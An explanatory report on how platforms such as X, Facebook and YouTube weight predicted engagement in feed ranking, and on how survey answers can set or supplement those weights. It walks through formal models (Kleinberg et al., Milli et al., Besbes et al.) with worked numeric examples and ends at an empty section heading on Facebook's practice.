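# Using surveys, interviews and focus groups to set engagement weights in recommender systems, and the limits of self-report

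## How a feed is scored and where survey answers enter

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X all use one for their feeds. Most large platforms rank items chiefly by engagement, meaning the actions users take on them, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and seconds of watching. The system predicts these actions for each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight that staff have chosen, and adds up the results to get the item's score. Platforms also ask users what they think of what they see, mostly in short surveys, sometimes in interviews and focus groups. Staff can use the answers to adjust the weights, include them in the sum, or use them to help decide whether a new version of the feed is better than the old one. It isn't obvious how well the answers capture what a person values, and how much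 they should count depends on that.

### From thousands of posts to a screenful

X's default feed, For You, draws posts from two sources. In the notes that accompany its public code, X describes Thunder, which supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, which searches posts from all other accounts. Phoenix is also the model that predicts how the user will react to each candidate post. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code with an AI's help, a few thousand candidates enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 allow for posts that a later visibility check removes.

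Facebook's Feed follows much the same order. According to Meta, the system gathers new posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups and computes thousands of signals about them, such as how often the user comments on videos and how many people have liked a post. More than 100 models use these signals to make predictions, which the system combines into one "relevance score" per post. It sorts the posts by that score, then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements. Short videos need an extra step because there are so many of them. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* explains that a lightweight model first cuts the candidates to between 10 and 100, and only those get the full set of predictions.

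### The scoring formula

The step that matters most here is the one where many predictions become one number. In its simplest form the calculation is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item (or a predicted quantity, such as seconds of viewing), and each w is the engagement weight for that action. The whole sum is the scoring formula; platforms also call it the value model. The p's come from machine learning and differ for every user and item. The w's are settings in a configuration file.

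Platforms rarely publish the weights w. X published its weights in August 2026 but kept the systems that predict rule violations private, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Antipov (2026) listed the main weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
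| Quoting | 5 |
| Sending in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score. A chance of reporting a thousand times smaller, 0.005%,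 subtracts 234 × 0.00005, or about 0.012. The large weight on reports therefore mostly compensates for how rare they are. Because every weight reflects both how much the platform cares about an action and how seldom people do it, readers can't infer the platform's values from the weights alone.

After computing the sum, X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, lowers the score of each further post by the same author, and reorders the posts so that neighbouring ones resemble each other less.

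The weights also change over time. When Twitter (now X) first described its formula in 2023, a reply carried 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026 the ratio was five, though the comparison is rough because the prediction models had also changed. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of later releases, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Meta gives no weights for Facebook's Feed. Internal documents disclose older ones, which this report covers in its account of Facebook's practice to 2022.

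### Who chooses the weights

Employees choose the weights, and much of what is public about how they do it comes from a single paper by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports on a one-day workshop where 18 people spent eight hours debating 20 propositions drafted by the organisers. The participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and some had formerly worked at an eighth platform. After the workshop, the authors revised the propositions and added whatever public evidence they could find on each one. Four of the ten authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest. The paper therefore contains two grades of evidence, public documents and statements such as "several platforms reported", which nobody outside the workshop can check.

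Platforms want the weights that most increase retention (whether users come back), which they measure by daily active users or sessions. They have good reason to think engagement helps. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a near-chronological feed, and over the next three months time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But the ordinary feed included many terms besides predicted engagement, so the experiment supports using the full formula over using none, and provides little evidence about any single weight.

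Finding the best weights is much harder. The direct method is a live test, in which the platform gives one random group of users new weights and compares their retention with everyone else's. Effects on retention are small and slow to appear, so each test needs many users and a long time. Trying just two values for each of the 15 weights in the table above would mean testing 32,768 combinations. The alternative is to search existing records for actions that correlate with users returning. This gives more precise estimates, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways no one can fully correct for. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best practice, but participants shared a rule of thumb that actions requiring more effort predict retention better. By this rule, a long comment is a better predictor than a short one, and a repost with text is better than a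 bare repost. Participants also considered bookmarks and follows better predictors than the few taps involved would suggest.

When tests don't settle a weight, staff rely on their judgement. In 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, concluded that the reply prediction was the largest cause of "ragebait" in users' feeds, because angry replies count as replies. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* quotes him as saying that staff gave the prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. JOPR reads the code as adding a bonus of 15 to the usual 5, which would make the weight four times as large. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Bier said the aim was to make the replies feel less like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Survey findings can also justify such a change,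 without depending on an executive's impression.

### What people do, say and would endorse

Suppose a woman opens YouTube at eleven at night and watches all of a forty-minute video about a celebrity's divorce. A formula with a large weight on watch time counts this as a success because it relies on revealed preference, which is what a person's behavior suggests they want. The next morning, a survey asks whether the video was worth her time, and she answers no. Her answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or liked. Both can differ from her reflective preference, which is what she would endorse after time, information and thought. Looking back over a month of viewing, she may decide that one such video a week is a good way to end a hard day but five are too many. In that case, her survey answer understated the value of an occasional video, and her watch time overstated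 the value of watching them often.

A platform can survey her at any of these points. A question that pops up as the video ends measures satisfaction in the moment, and she might well have tapped "very good". A question the next morning measures her judgement afterwards. A night's delay isn't enough for endorsement on reflection, which requires her to consider her viewing as a whole and what she wants from it, and a one-tap question does little to prompt that. The timing and wording of a question determine which of these it measures. "Was this worth your time?" sounds like a request for a judgement afterwards, but if it appears under a post that someone has only just finished, the answers will mostly reflect the feeling of the moment. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user opens the next one, which allows at least some distance. "Do you want to see more posts like this?"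 is about the future and may elicit an intention that the user will not keep. Two surveys can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Actions are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, and who may be responding to the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Time spent looking is even harder to interpret, since people slow down for things they would never choose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out such involuntary signals. By JOPR's reading, the formula has since added time spent looking, at a weight of 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

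### Kinds of metric and levels of objective

Arguments about feeds often go wrong because people use one word for several things. Cunningham and colleagues sort what platforms measure into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A measure of a user's choice to use the platform at all | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
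| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same whoever views it | Toxicity, spam, informativeness |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one particular item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their whole experience or attitude | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being |
| User control | A setting that governs what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

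Surveys and controls are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because the same words, "see less", have been used for both. They differ in who gets to respond. A control is always available to everyone, but on most platforms only a few percent of users ever touch one, apart from the follow button. A survey typically goes to a random sample of users and items. This gives the platform far fewer responses, but it keeps a small number of very active people from supplying most of them, as happens with likes and comments. The people who answer are still not a random subset of those asked, which introduces errors.

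The paper also separates four senses in which a company can "maximise" something. A topline objective is the figure that a team or the whole company uses to set its direction, such as daily active users or revenue. A holdback objective is a team's goal over 6 to 12 months, which the company measures by comparison with a group of users it keeps on the old system (a holdout). A launch objective is what staff look at in a test of one or two weeks to decide whether to release a feature. A value function objective is a term in the scoring formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

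A platform's ranking formula may maximise engagement even though the company would give up clicks for returning users if it could tell in time that the trade was a good one. For example, YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%, and a team that judged launches by watch time would have dropped the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group, which hadn't received the change.

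### Three uses for an answer

Survey answers can enter this machinery in three places.

Survey answers can guide the choice of weights. The platform asks a sample of users whether certain posts were worth their time and compares their answers with how they acted on those posts. If people comment about as often on posts they thought a waste as on posts they valued, a predicted comment is poor evidence of value and its weight should fall. The weight on bookmarks should rise if people bookmark almost nothing but posts they valued. The next section derives a formula for the best weights. A few thousand answers may be enough, and once staff have set the weights, the feed scores posts using only predicted actions. But two posts with the same predicted actions still get the same score, however differently users would judge them. This is the least publicly documented of the three uses. Cunningham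 and colleagues document the other two but give no case of a platform that set its weights from surveys.

A predicted answer can also become a term in the formula. Almost no one has answered a survey about the post the system is scoring, so the platform trains a model on the few answers it has to estimate what any user would say about any item. In principle, this is the same as predicting a like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already doing it. Meta's list of predictions for Facebook's Feed includes how likely the user is to find a post worth their time and how likely they are to find a news article informative. Meta divides the list into three groups, ordered by how well they indicate value, and puts both of these predictions in the second. Its list of significant predictions for Reels consists of actions such as watching, skipping, liking and hiding, and includes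 no survey answers, though Meta presents the list as a selection. At X, JOPR found that the twelfth slot of the feed has a place reserved for a survey, but JOPR does not connect the answers to the score.

These models are weak. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, and several said that a single model did better on some kinds of content than others, such as cats and politics. The extra term's effect on retention is also less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that item-level surveys can increase retention further, but in the body, several platforms report that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention while others of their surveys did not, and its authors know of no clear public evidence of the effect.

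Finally, staff can use survey answers to judge any kind of change. In 2022 Facebook tested a ranking term for predicted dislike, trained on "lightweight" negative feedback such as tapping the X in a post's corner. The term contained no survey answers, but Facebook used surveys to measure its effect. "Worth your time" responses rose by 3.3% against the control group, and responses that a post led to useful political discussion rose by 4.3%. Two platforms at the workshop also used questions about overall satisfaction to evaluate launches or long-term progress. Participants agreed that most ranking changes barely move such broad measures, so only the largest platforms have enough users to detect an effect.

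A platform that uses the same survey both to score posts and to evaluate the feed should expect favorable results. If the formula gives higher scores to posts that users will probably call worth their time, a rise in "worth your time" answers shows that the prediction model works, but it is weak evidence that users are better off. Asking a different question or measuring retention some months later would be a stronger test.

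### Three posts, two orders

An example with invented numbers shows what adding a survey term does. A click has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 4. The candidates are a headline that withholds the fact the reader wants to know, a friend's holiday photo, and a long article about school closures in the user's town. On clicks and likes alone, the headline ranks first, with a score of 0.30 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.38.

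Now add the predicted probability that the user would call the post worth their time, with a weight of 0.5.

| Post | Chance of click | Chance of like | Score on actions | Chance of "worth my time" | Score with survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Local article | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

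The order reverses, but only because of the weight given to the survey answers. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the photo comes first, the headline second, and the article stays last. Even after asking users for their opinion, the platform still has to decide how much that opinion should count.

The example also makes the survey model look better at telling posts apart than it is likely to be. If half of all answers are "yes", and the model's predictions are well calibrated and correlate with the answers at 0.2, the predictions will have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Most will then fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and a spread from 0.2 to 0.8 will be rare. If the predictions in the table were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the weight stayed at 0.5, the headline would score 0.58, the photo 0.59 and the article 0.54. The photo would move just ahead of the headline, and the article would be last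 again. Staff would have to raise the survey weight above 1 to bring the article to the top. The survey term would then outweigh clicks and likes together on all three posts, even though its predictions correlate with real answers at only 0.2.

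## Formal models of engagement, value and the best weights

The right weight for any term in the scoring formula, including a survey term, depends on how closely the signal tracks what users value and how accurately the platform can predict it. A 2023 paper gives a formula for this weight. To apply it, a platform needs a measure of value, and behaviour is an unreliable one because people often do things they would rather not do.

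### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the bowl will be moved away. Similarly, a platform can't tell from a long session whether the user wants more of the same content. Kleinberg and colleagues leave advertising revenue out of the argument and assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy. In their account, it goes wrong because it relies on revealed preference.

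Their user has two selves, which they call system 1 and system 2. The reflective self (system 2) weighs up what a visit is worth and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self (system 1) just reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self has had any say. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- W is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.
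- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self stays interested.
- m, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

During the first part of a session the reflective self is still interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item yields v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another m/(1 − m) items on average, which yield nothing and cost W each. Adding up,

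items per session = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

utility per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

If the utility would come out negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and let the platform vary nothing but moreishness.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
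| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 items to 15, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always come at the point where the visit is worth nothing to the user. A platform that instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, would also have sessions of 14 items. Each session would be worth 7 to the user instead of 1, but session length alone would not distinguish the two platforms.

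Moreishness isn't always bad. Moreish content is often also more enjoyable, so suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.4m. A moreishness of 0.5 now gives the user a utility of 6, compared with 5 at zero moreishness. Sessions are still longest, at nearly 19 items, where utility has fallen to zero. A platform that optimizes for session length will therefore increase moreishness beyond the level that is best for the user.

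Engagement can also mislead when there's no impulsive self, if the content keeps people interested for longer but gives them less per item. A tutorial spread over twenty short videos worth 1.2 each yields 20 × 0.2 = 4, while ten videos worth 1.5 each yield 10 × 0.5 = 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If the platform's content is never very moreish and all of roughly equal value, maximising engagement does little harm. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.02 of 1.5 and the best available sessions last about ten items, then by their bound the user loses no more than about 0.5 out of a utility of around 5.

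The paper contains no data, so it doesn't measure how moreish any real feed is. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) asserts that engagement data over-represent fast, reactive choices. That would make the worry a practical one, but how much it matters depends on the size of the effect, which the two-selves model doesn't estimate. In the model, users also correctly judge what a visit will be worth and never form habits. Most importantly, Kleinberg and colleagues make a moral choice when they count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks that a late-night gossip video was fun, and that the guilt next morning is the distortion, would draw different conclusions from the same session.

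It is also unclear which actions reflect which self. In a later model, from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective self decides whether to respond to a recommendation and the impulsive self determines for how long. A click would then be better evidence than watch time of what the user wants. This reverses the usual worry about clickbait, in which the click is impulsive and staying shows real interest.

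### What a few answers can diagnose

Kleinberg and colleagues consider surveys poorly suited to optimising a feed because they yield too few answers to judge every change. They propose using the answers to check whether engagement is a good guide to utility for the content in question. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to improve survey answers, the platform can keep optimising engagement, for which it has plenty of data. If those changes tend to worsen the answers, it should rely on engagement less. This is a more modest use of surveys than including their answers as a term in the scoring formula.

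They also suggest asking users after each session how satisfied they were, then comparing sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. This test is easier to run than an experiment but also easier to misread. According to their theorem, satisfaction eventually rises with length whenever the span q is greater than the moreishness m, however much harm the moreishness does. In the example with q = 0.9 and m = 0.8, the formula behind the theorem gives an average utility of about −0.3 for sessions of 10 items and about 4.4 for sessions of 30. Someone who compared only those two groups would conclude that long sessions are good for people, even though moreishness has cut the average utility of a session from 5 to 1. A platform can avoid this mistake by running the survey as part of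 an experiment that changes the content for a random group.

Surveys can ask more directly how much time people had wanted to spend. In the model, the gap between wanted and actual use is m/(1 − m) items, so the answers measure moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising the gap, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it and the most valuable content may be somewhat moreish.

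A platform can diagnose some problems without a survey. It can insert a suggested break, and if many people leave at that moment, the impulsive self had probably been keeping them there. It can also count how many people open the app. Since the reflective self makes that decision, the model gives some support to the platforms' preference for retention over engagement. Longer sessions with fewer users are a bad sign. But retention is a coarse measure, because someone who gets a value of 1 from a visit turns up as reliably as someone who gets 5.

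### An anchor instead of a survey

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to infer value from behaviour. They assume that a user either values a recommendation or doesn't, and that nobody can observe which. Clicks, replies and other behaviours are evidence of value, but nobody can directly calculate how strong that evidence is without observing value itself. So they choose one behaviour, the anchor, assume how it relates to value, and use it to work out how the other behaviours do. They tried this on Twitter's notifications with the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that users never tap it on a notification they value.

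In the simplest version of the arithmetic, users never tap "See less often" on notifications they value. Suppose they value half of all notifications and tap the button on 1% of the total. They must then tap it on 2% of the ones they don't value. Now suppose they tap it on 0.1% of the notifications whose tweet they go on to like. If users tap the button on 2% of unvalued notifications whatever else they do, then 5% of the notifications with liked tweets must be unvalued, because 2% of 5% is 0.1%. So when a user likes the tweet, the probability that they valued the notification is 95%. The same calculation works for every other behaviour, without anyone having to set weights.

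The weak step is "whatever else they do". People often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Because opening therefore goes together with tapping "See less often", the simple arithmetic mistakenly counts it as a sign of dislike. Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of their model to three days of data. One ignored all links between behaviours. Another accounted for behaviours that require others, such as having to open a tweet before replying. The full version also accounted for clicking or opening making a tap on "See less often" more likely. The table gives each version's probability of value given a behaviour, starting from 0.5.

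| Behaviour | No links | Required steps only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The first version gives negative probabilities, which are impossible, so it is wrong. In the second, most behaviours count as evidence against value. The full version looks reasonable, and it captures things that a weighted sum can't. For example, a long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.91) and weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.64).

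Most of the evidence for the inferred values, though, is that they look reasonable. Milli and colleagues expected certain behaviours to indicate value more strongly than others, and they kept the version of the model that matched those expectations. They propose checking the inferred values against users' survey answers but don't report having done so. The value inferred for replies shows why this check would be useful. They note that people may reply because they are angry, which is how X later came to have its ragebait problem. In the model, an angry person who replies but never taps "See less often" looks like a satisfied one. The choice of anchor determines what "value" means, and this anchor comes close to defining it as not tapping "See less often". A platform could use a survey answer as the anchor instead, but any error in the answers would then affect every other inferred value.

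### Whether people value something, and how much

The anchor method distinguishes between valued and unvalued items but not between an item someone quite liked and one they loved. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that this second distinction can matter a lot. In their model, a platform shows two items at each visit and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are fairly good for everybody, while niche items are dull for most people and wonderful for a few. Each pick adds the same amount to engagement, however much the user got from the item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the users who love niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item, so the platform never learns who those users are.

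Their alternative starts by showing one item of each kind, then stops showing niche items to users who don't respond to them. For a platform that values future visits nearly as much as present ones, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%, without measuring utility. The 53% depends on the model's assumption that the rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each of them gains. If they are one user in 1,000, a niche item is worth 999 to each enthusiast, on a scale where a popular item is worth 1. The other 999 users lose a little while the platform experiments. The pattern was the same in simulations with less extreme distributions, as long as few enough people liked the niche items.

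A yes-or-no survey, like a click, doesn't measure how much someone valued a post. A reader who loved the post and one who mildly liked it would both answer "yes" when asked whether it was worth their time.

### Deriving the best weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, keep the ordinary weighted sum and ask which weights serve the user best. Their model has one user and two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. The platform serves the user well if it gives that item the higher score.

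Two properties of a behaviour matter for this. One is its value-faithfulness f, which is how much more likely the user is to perform it on the better item than on the worse one. If people like 30% of the items they value and 10% of the items they don't, the value-faithfulness of a like is 0.2. The other is the variance σ² of the prediction. A model trained on limited data makes larger errors for some behaviours than for others.

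The average gap between the two scores is w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ. Each item's predictions have their own errors, so the variance of the gap is 2(w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²). If the errors follow the normal distribution, then

probability that the better item ranks first = Φ( (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) / √(2(w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Φ always rises with the number inside it, so the best weights are the ones that make the fraction as large as possible.

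To find them, write a for the list of numbers wᵢσᵢ and b for the list of numbers fᵢ/σᵢ. Apart from the constant √2, the fraction becomes (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / √(a₁² + … + aₙ²). This is the length of the vector b multiplied by the cosine of the angle between a and b. The platform can't change b, which consists of facts about users and predictions. It can only turn a, and the cosine is greatest when a points in the same direction as b. So wᵢσᵢ must be proportional to fᵢ/σᵢ, which gives

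wᵢ ∝ fᵢ / σᵢ²

The best weight on a behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the items.

X's large negative weight on reports, which mostly offsets their rarity, fits this formula. If a behaviour's predictions are all divided by a thousand, its faithfulness falls by a factor of a thousand and its variance by a factor of a million, so its best weight rises a thousandfold. In practice, the model also has fewer examples of a rare behaviour to learn from, so its predictions are noisier relative to their size and the weight should rise by less.

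People who post will try to exploit the weights, for instance by writing misleading headlines if clicks count for a lot. Milli and colleagues find that the best weights for users stay the same when their model includes this behaviour. The model has two producers who find manipulation equally hard, so they put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out. Because that effort is wasted, producers would be better off with different weights that favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. I have little trust that the best weights for users would stay the same outside the model. When one publisher is much better at clickbait than another, the efforts no longer cancel, and users also have a reason to want weights that are hard to game.

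### Measuring value-faithfulness with a survey

In an appendix, Milli and colleagues suggest how a platform could estimate f from survey answers. They describe the estimate as the rate of the behaviour on valued items minus its rate on unvalued items, but their formula divides both counts by the same total. This gives the right proportions only if half the answers are "yes". If 80% are "yes", a behaviour that people perform on 10% of valued items and 10% of unvalued items scores 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, when it should score zero.

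If some people tap the wrong button at random, it does little damage, because the measured faithfulness of every behaviour shrinks by the same factor and the weights keep their proportions. Errors do more damage when they are correlated with a behaviour. For example, if people who have just recommended a post to a friend are reluctant to admit that it wasn't worth reading, recommending will look more faithful than it is and get too much weight.

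In an example with two signals, clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, and recommendations have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.30. (The scale is arbitrary, because predicted probabilities couldn't vary that much.) Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 4 for clicks and 2 for recommendations, so the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The average gap between the scores is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.333. The gap's variance is 2 × (4/9 × 0.05 + 1/9 × 0.30) = 0.111, so its standard deviation is also 0.333. The average gap is therefore one standard deviation, and the better item ranks first 84% of the time.

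Now suppose the survey overstated the second figure, and the true faithfulness of a recommendation is only 0.2.

| Weights on clicks and recommendations | Better item first if the survey is right | Better item first if the true figure is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 (faithfulness divided by variance) | 84% | 73% |
| 1/4 and 3/4 (faithfulness only) | 80% | 63% |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 83% | 68% |
| Clicks only | 74% | 74% |
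| 6/7 and 1/7 (best if the true figure is 0.2) | 81% | 75% |

If the survey is right, ignoring variance leaves the user four percentage points worse off, and even equal weights do better. If the survey is wrong, the platform expects 84% and gets 73%, slightly less than it would have got from clicks alone. Most of the shortfall arises because recommendations are less informative than the survey suggested, and no weights could have done better than 75%.

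The formula also gives some protection against a bad survey, because it had already given recommendations a fairly low weight to account for their noisy predictions. A platform that set weights by faithfulness alone would have fallen to 63%. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, adding recommendations improves on clicks alone as long as their true faithfulness is above about 0.23. The survey would have to overstate their faithfulness by a factor of more than two and a half before adding them did harm.

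### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each link, the data include counts of views and six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry), broken down by age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and the researchers corrected for it. They estimated weights from one month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's links, considering only those with at least 100,000 views.

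The researchers had no survey, so they defined value by the "love" reaction. They counted each love as one unit of value and every other reaction according to how strongly it correlated with love. They also used these correlations as the reactions' value-faithfulness. They then compared three sets of weights: those from the formula, those based on faithfulness alone, and Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every reaction other than a like as five likes. The formula put the most weight on love and wow, while faithfulness alone put the most on love and like.

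The formula's weights produced a ranking with more value than either of the others. That supports the claim about variance, since the weights based on faithfulness alone were chosen for the same measure of value but produced less of it. It doesn't show that people got more out of the links, because "value" here means love reactions and whatever goes along with them. People may well give a love reaction to a picture of a puppy and not to an article about a local hospital closing, even if the article is what they value. The new rankings were also the same for everyone and existed only in the analysis, so no user saw them.

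The top links also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from sites that experts rated more highly. These results are more interesting because neither measure depends on the love reaction. But they still reflect the kind of link that gets love reactions more than they reflect the formula, which might have produced a much worse list with "angry" as the anchor.

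### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the errors in the different predictions are independent. Often one model predicts all the behaviours from the same information, so when it overestimates clicks it will probably overestimate recommendations too. When errors are correlated, the best weights come from multiplying the faithfulness figures by the inverse of the errors' covariance matrix. In the example, if the survey is right and the errors correlate at 0.5, the best weights change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.57 and 0.43, and the better item ranks first just under 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are about 0.10 and 0.90, but keeping the original weights would still reduce how often the better item ranks first by less than a percentage point. The best weights can therefore be very sensitive to the assumptions even when the choice of weights hardly affects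 the quality of the ranking, which is reassuring for anyone who has to choose weights without good estimates.

The errors also have to be roughly normally distributed. They won't be for a rare behaviour, where most predictions are close to zero and a few are much higher. The fraction in the formula then no longer determines how often the better item wins, so the weights that maximise it may not be the best.

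Real feeds rank hundreds of items, not two. Milli and colleagues simulated longer lists and found that the formula still worked well when all valued items attracted clicks and recommendations at the same average rates. When some valued items attracted many more than others, the best weights differed noticeably from the formula's. The second case is closer to a real feed, where people value both a friend's wedding photo and a tax guide but respond to them quite differently.

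*Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed, points out that some users like almost everything. Their predicted likes contribute more to the sum for every post, regardless of what the post itself adds. A single set of weights can't be right for both these users and people who rarely like anything. Instagram tunes its weights with online Bayesian optimisation rather than deriving them from a formula. This method tries out settings on live users and uses the results to choose what to try next, aiming at a few headline metrics. Because Instagram tunes all the weights together, adding a new term upsets the balance of the existing ones. The platform therefore couldn't work out the weight of a survey term separately and add it to the sum.

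The most important assumption for surveys is that each item has one true value to the user. Milli and colleagues mean its value on reflection, but the formula doesn't specify how to measure that. If a survey measures momentary satisfaction instead, the formula will give the best weights for producing momentary satisfaction. The formula also treats the value as fixed, though a feed may change what its users want.

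Even with a perfect survey, a single average can hide the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Suppose that people watch science videos longer when they value them, and gossip videos longer when they regret them. Watch time might then have an average faithfulness close to zero, and the formula would give it almost no weight. If faithfulness were measured separately for each kind of video, watch time would get a positive weight for science and a negative one for gossip. A platform would need enough answers about each kind of content to see the difference, but far fewer than it would need to predict everyone's answer about every post.

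## What documents show of Facebook's and YouTube's practice to 2022

Facebook has surveyed enough people to estimate directly how well a like or a comment reflects what they value. Its internal files show that staff instead used the answers mostly to support weights they had derived largely from behaviour, and later to predict which posts people would disapprove of.

Most of these files come from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. News organisations then obtained redacted copies. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of the files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, with outside experts advising on redactions. They withheld two parts of a series of notes on Facebook's main metric because those parts contained sensitive information.

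A leaked memo is good evidence that an employee reported a figure or argued for a change, but weaker evidence of how the feed later worked. For example, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated post from the files, announces a month-long test of three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. It sets aside 3% of users for the three treatments and 1% for the control group, but because it is a plan, it doesn't show which treatment worked.

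Company statements can understate the weights a platform uses. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes". Internal documents show that they counted five times as much, as Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021).

### From reactions to "meaningful social interactions"

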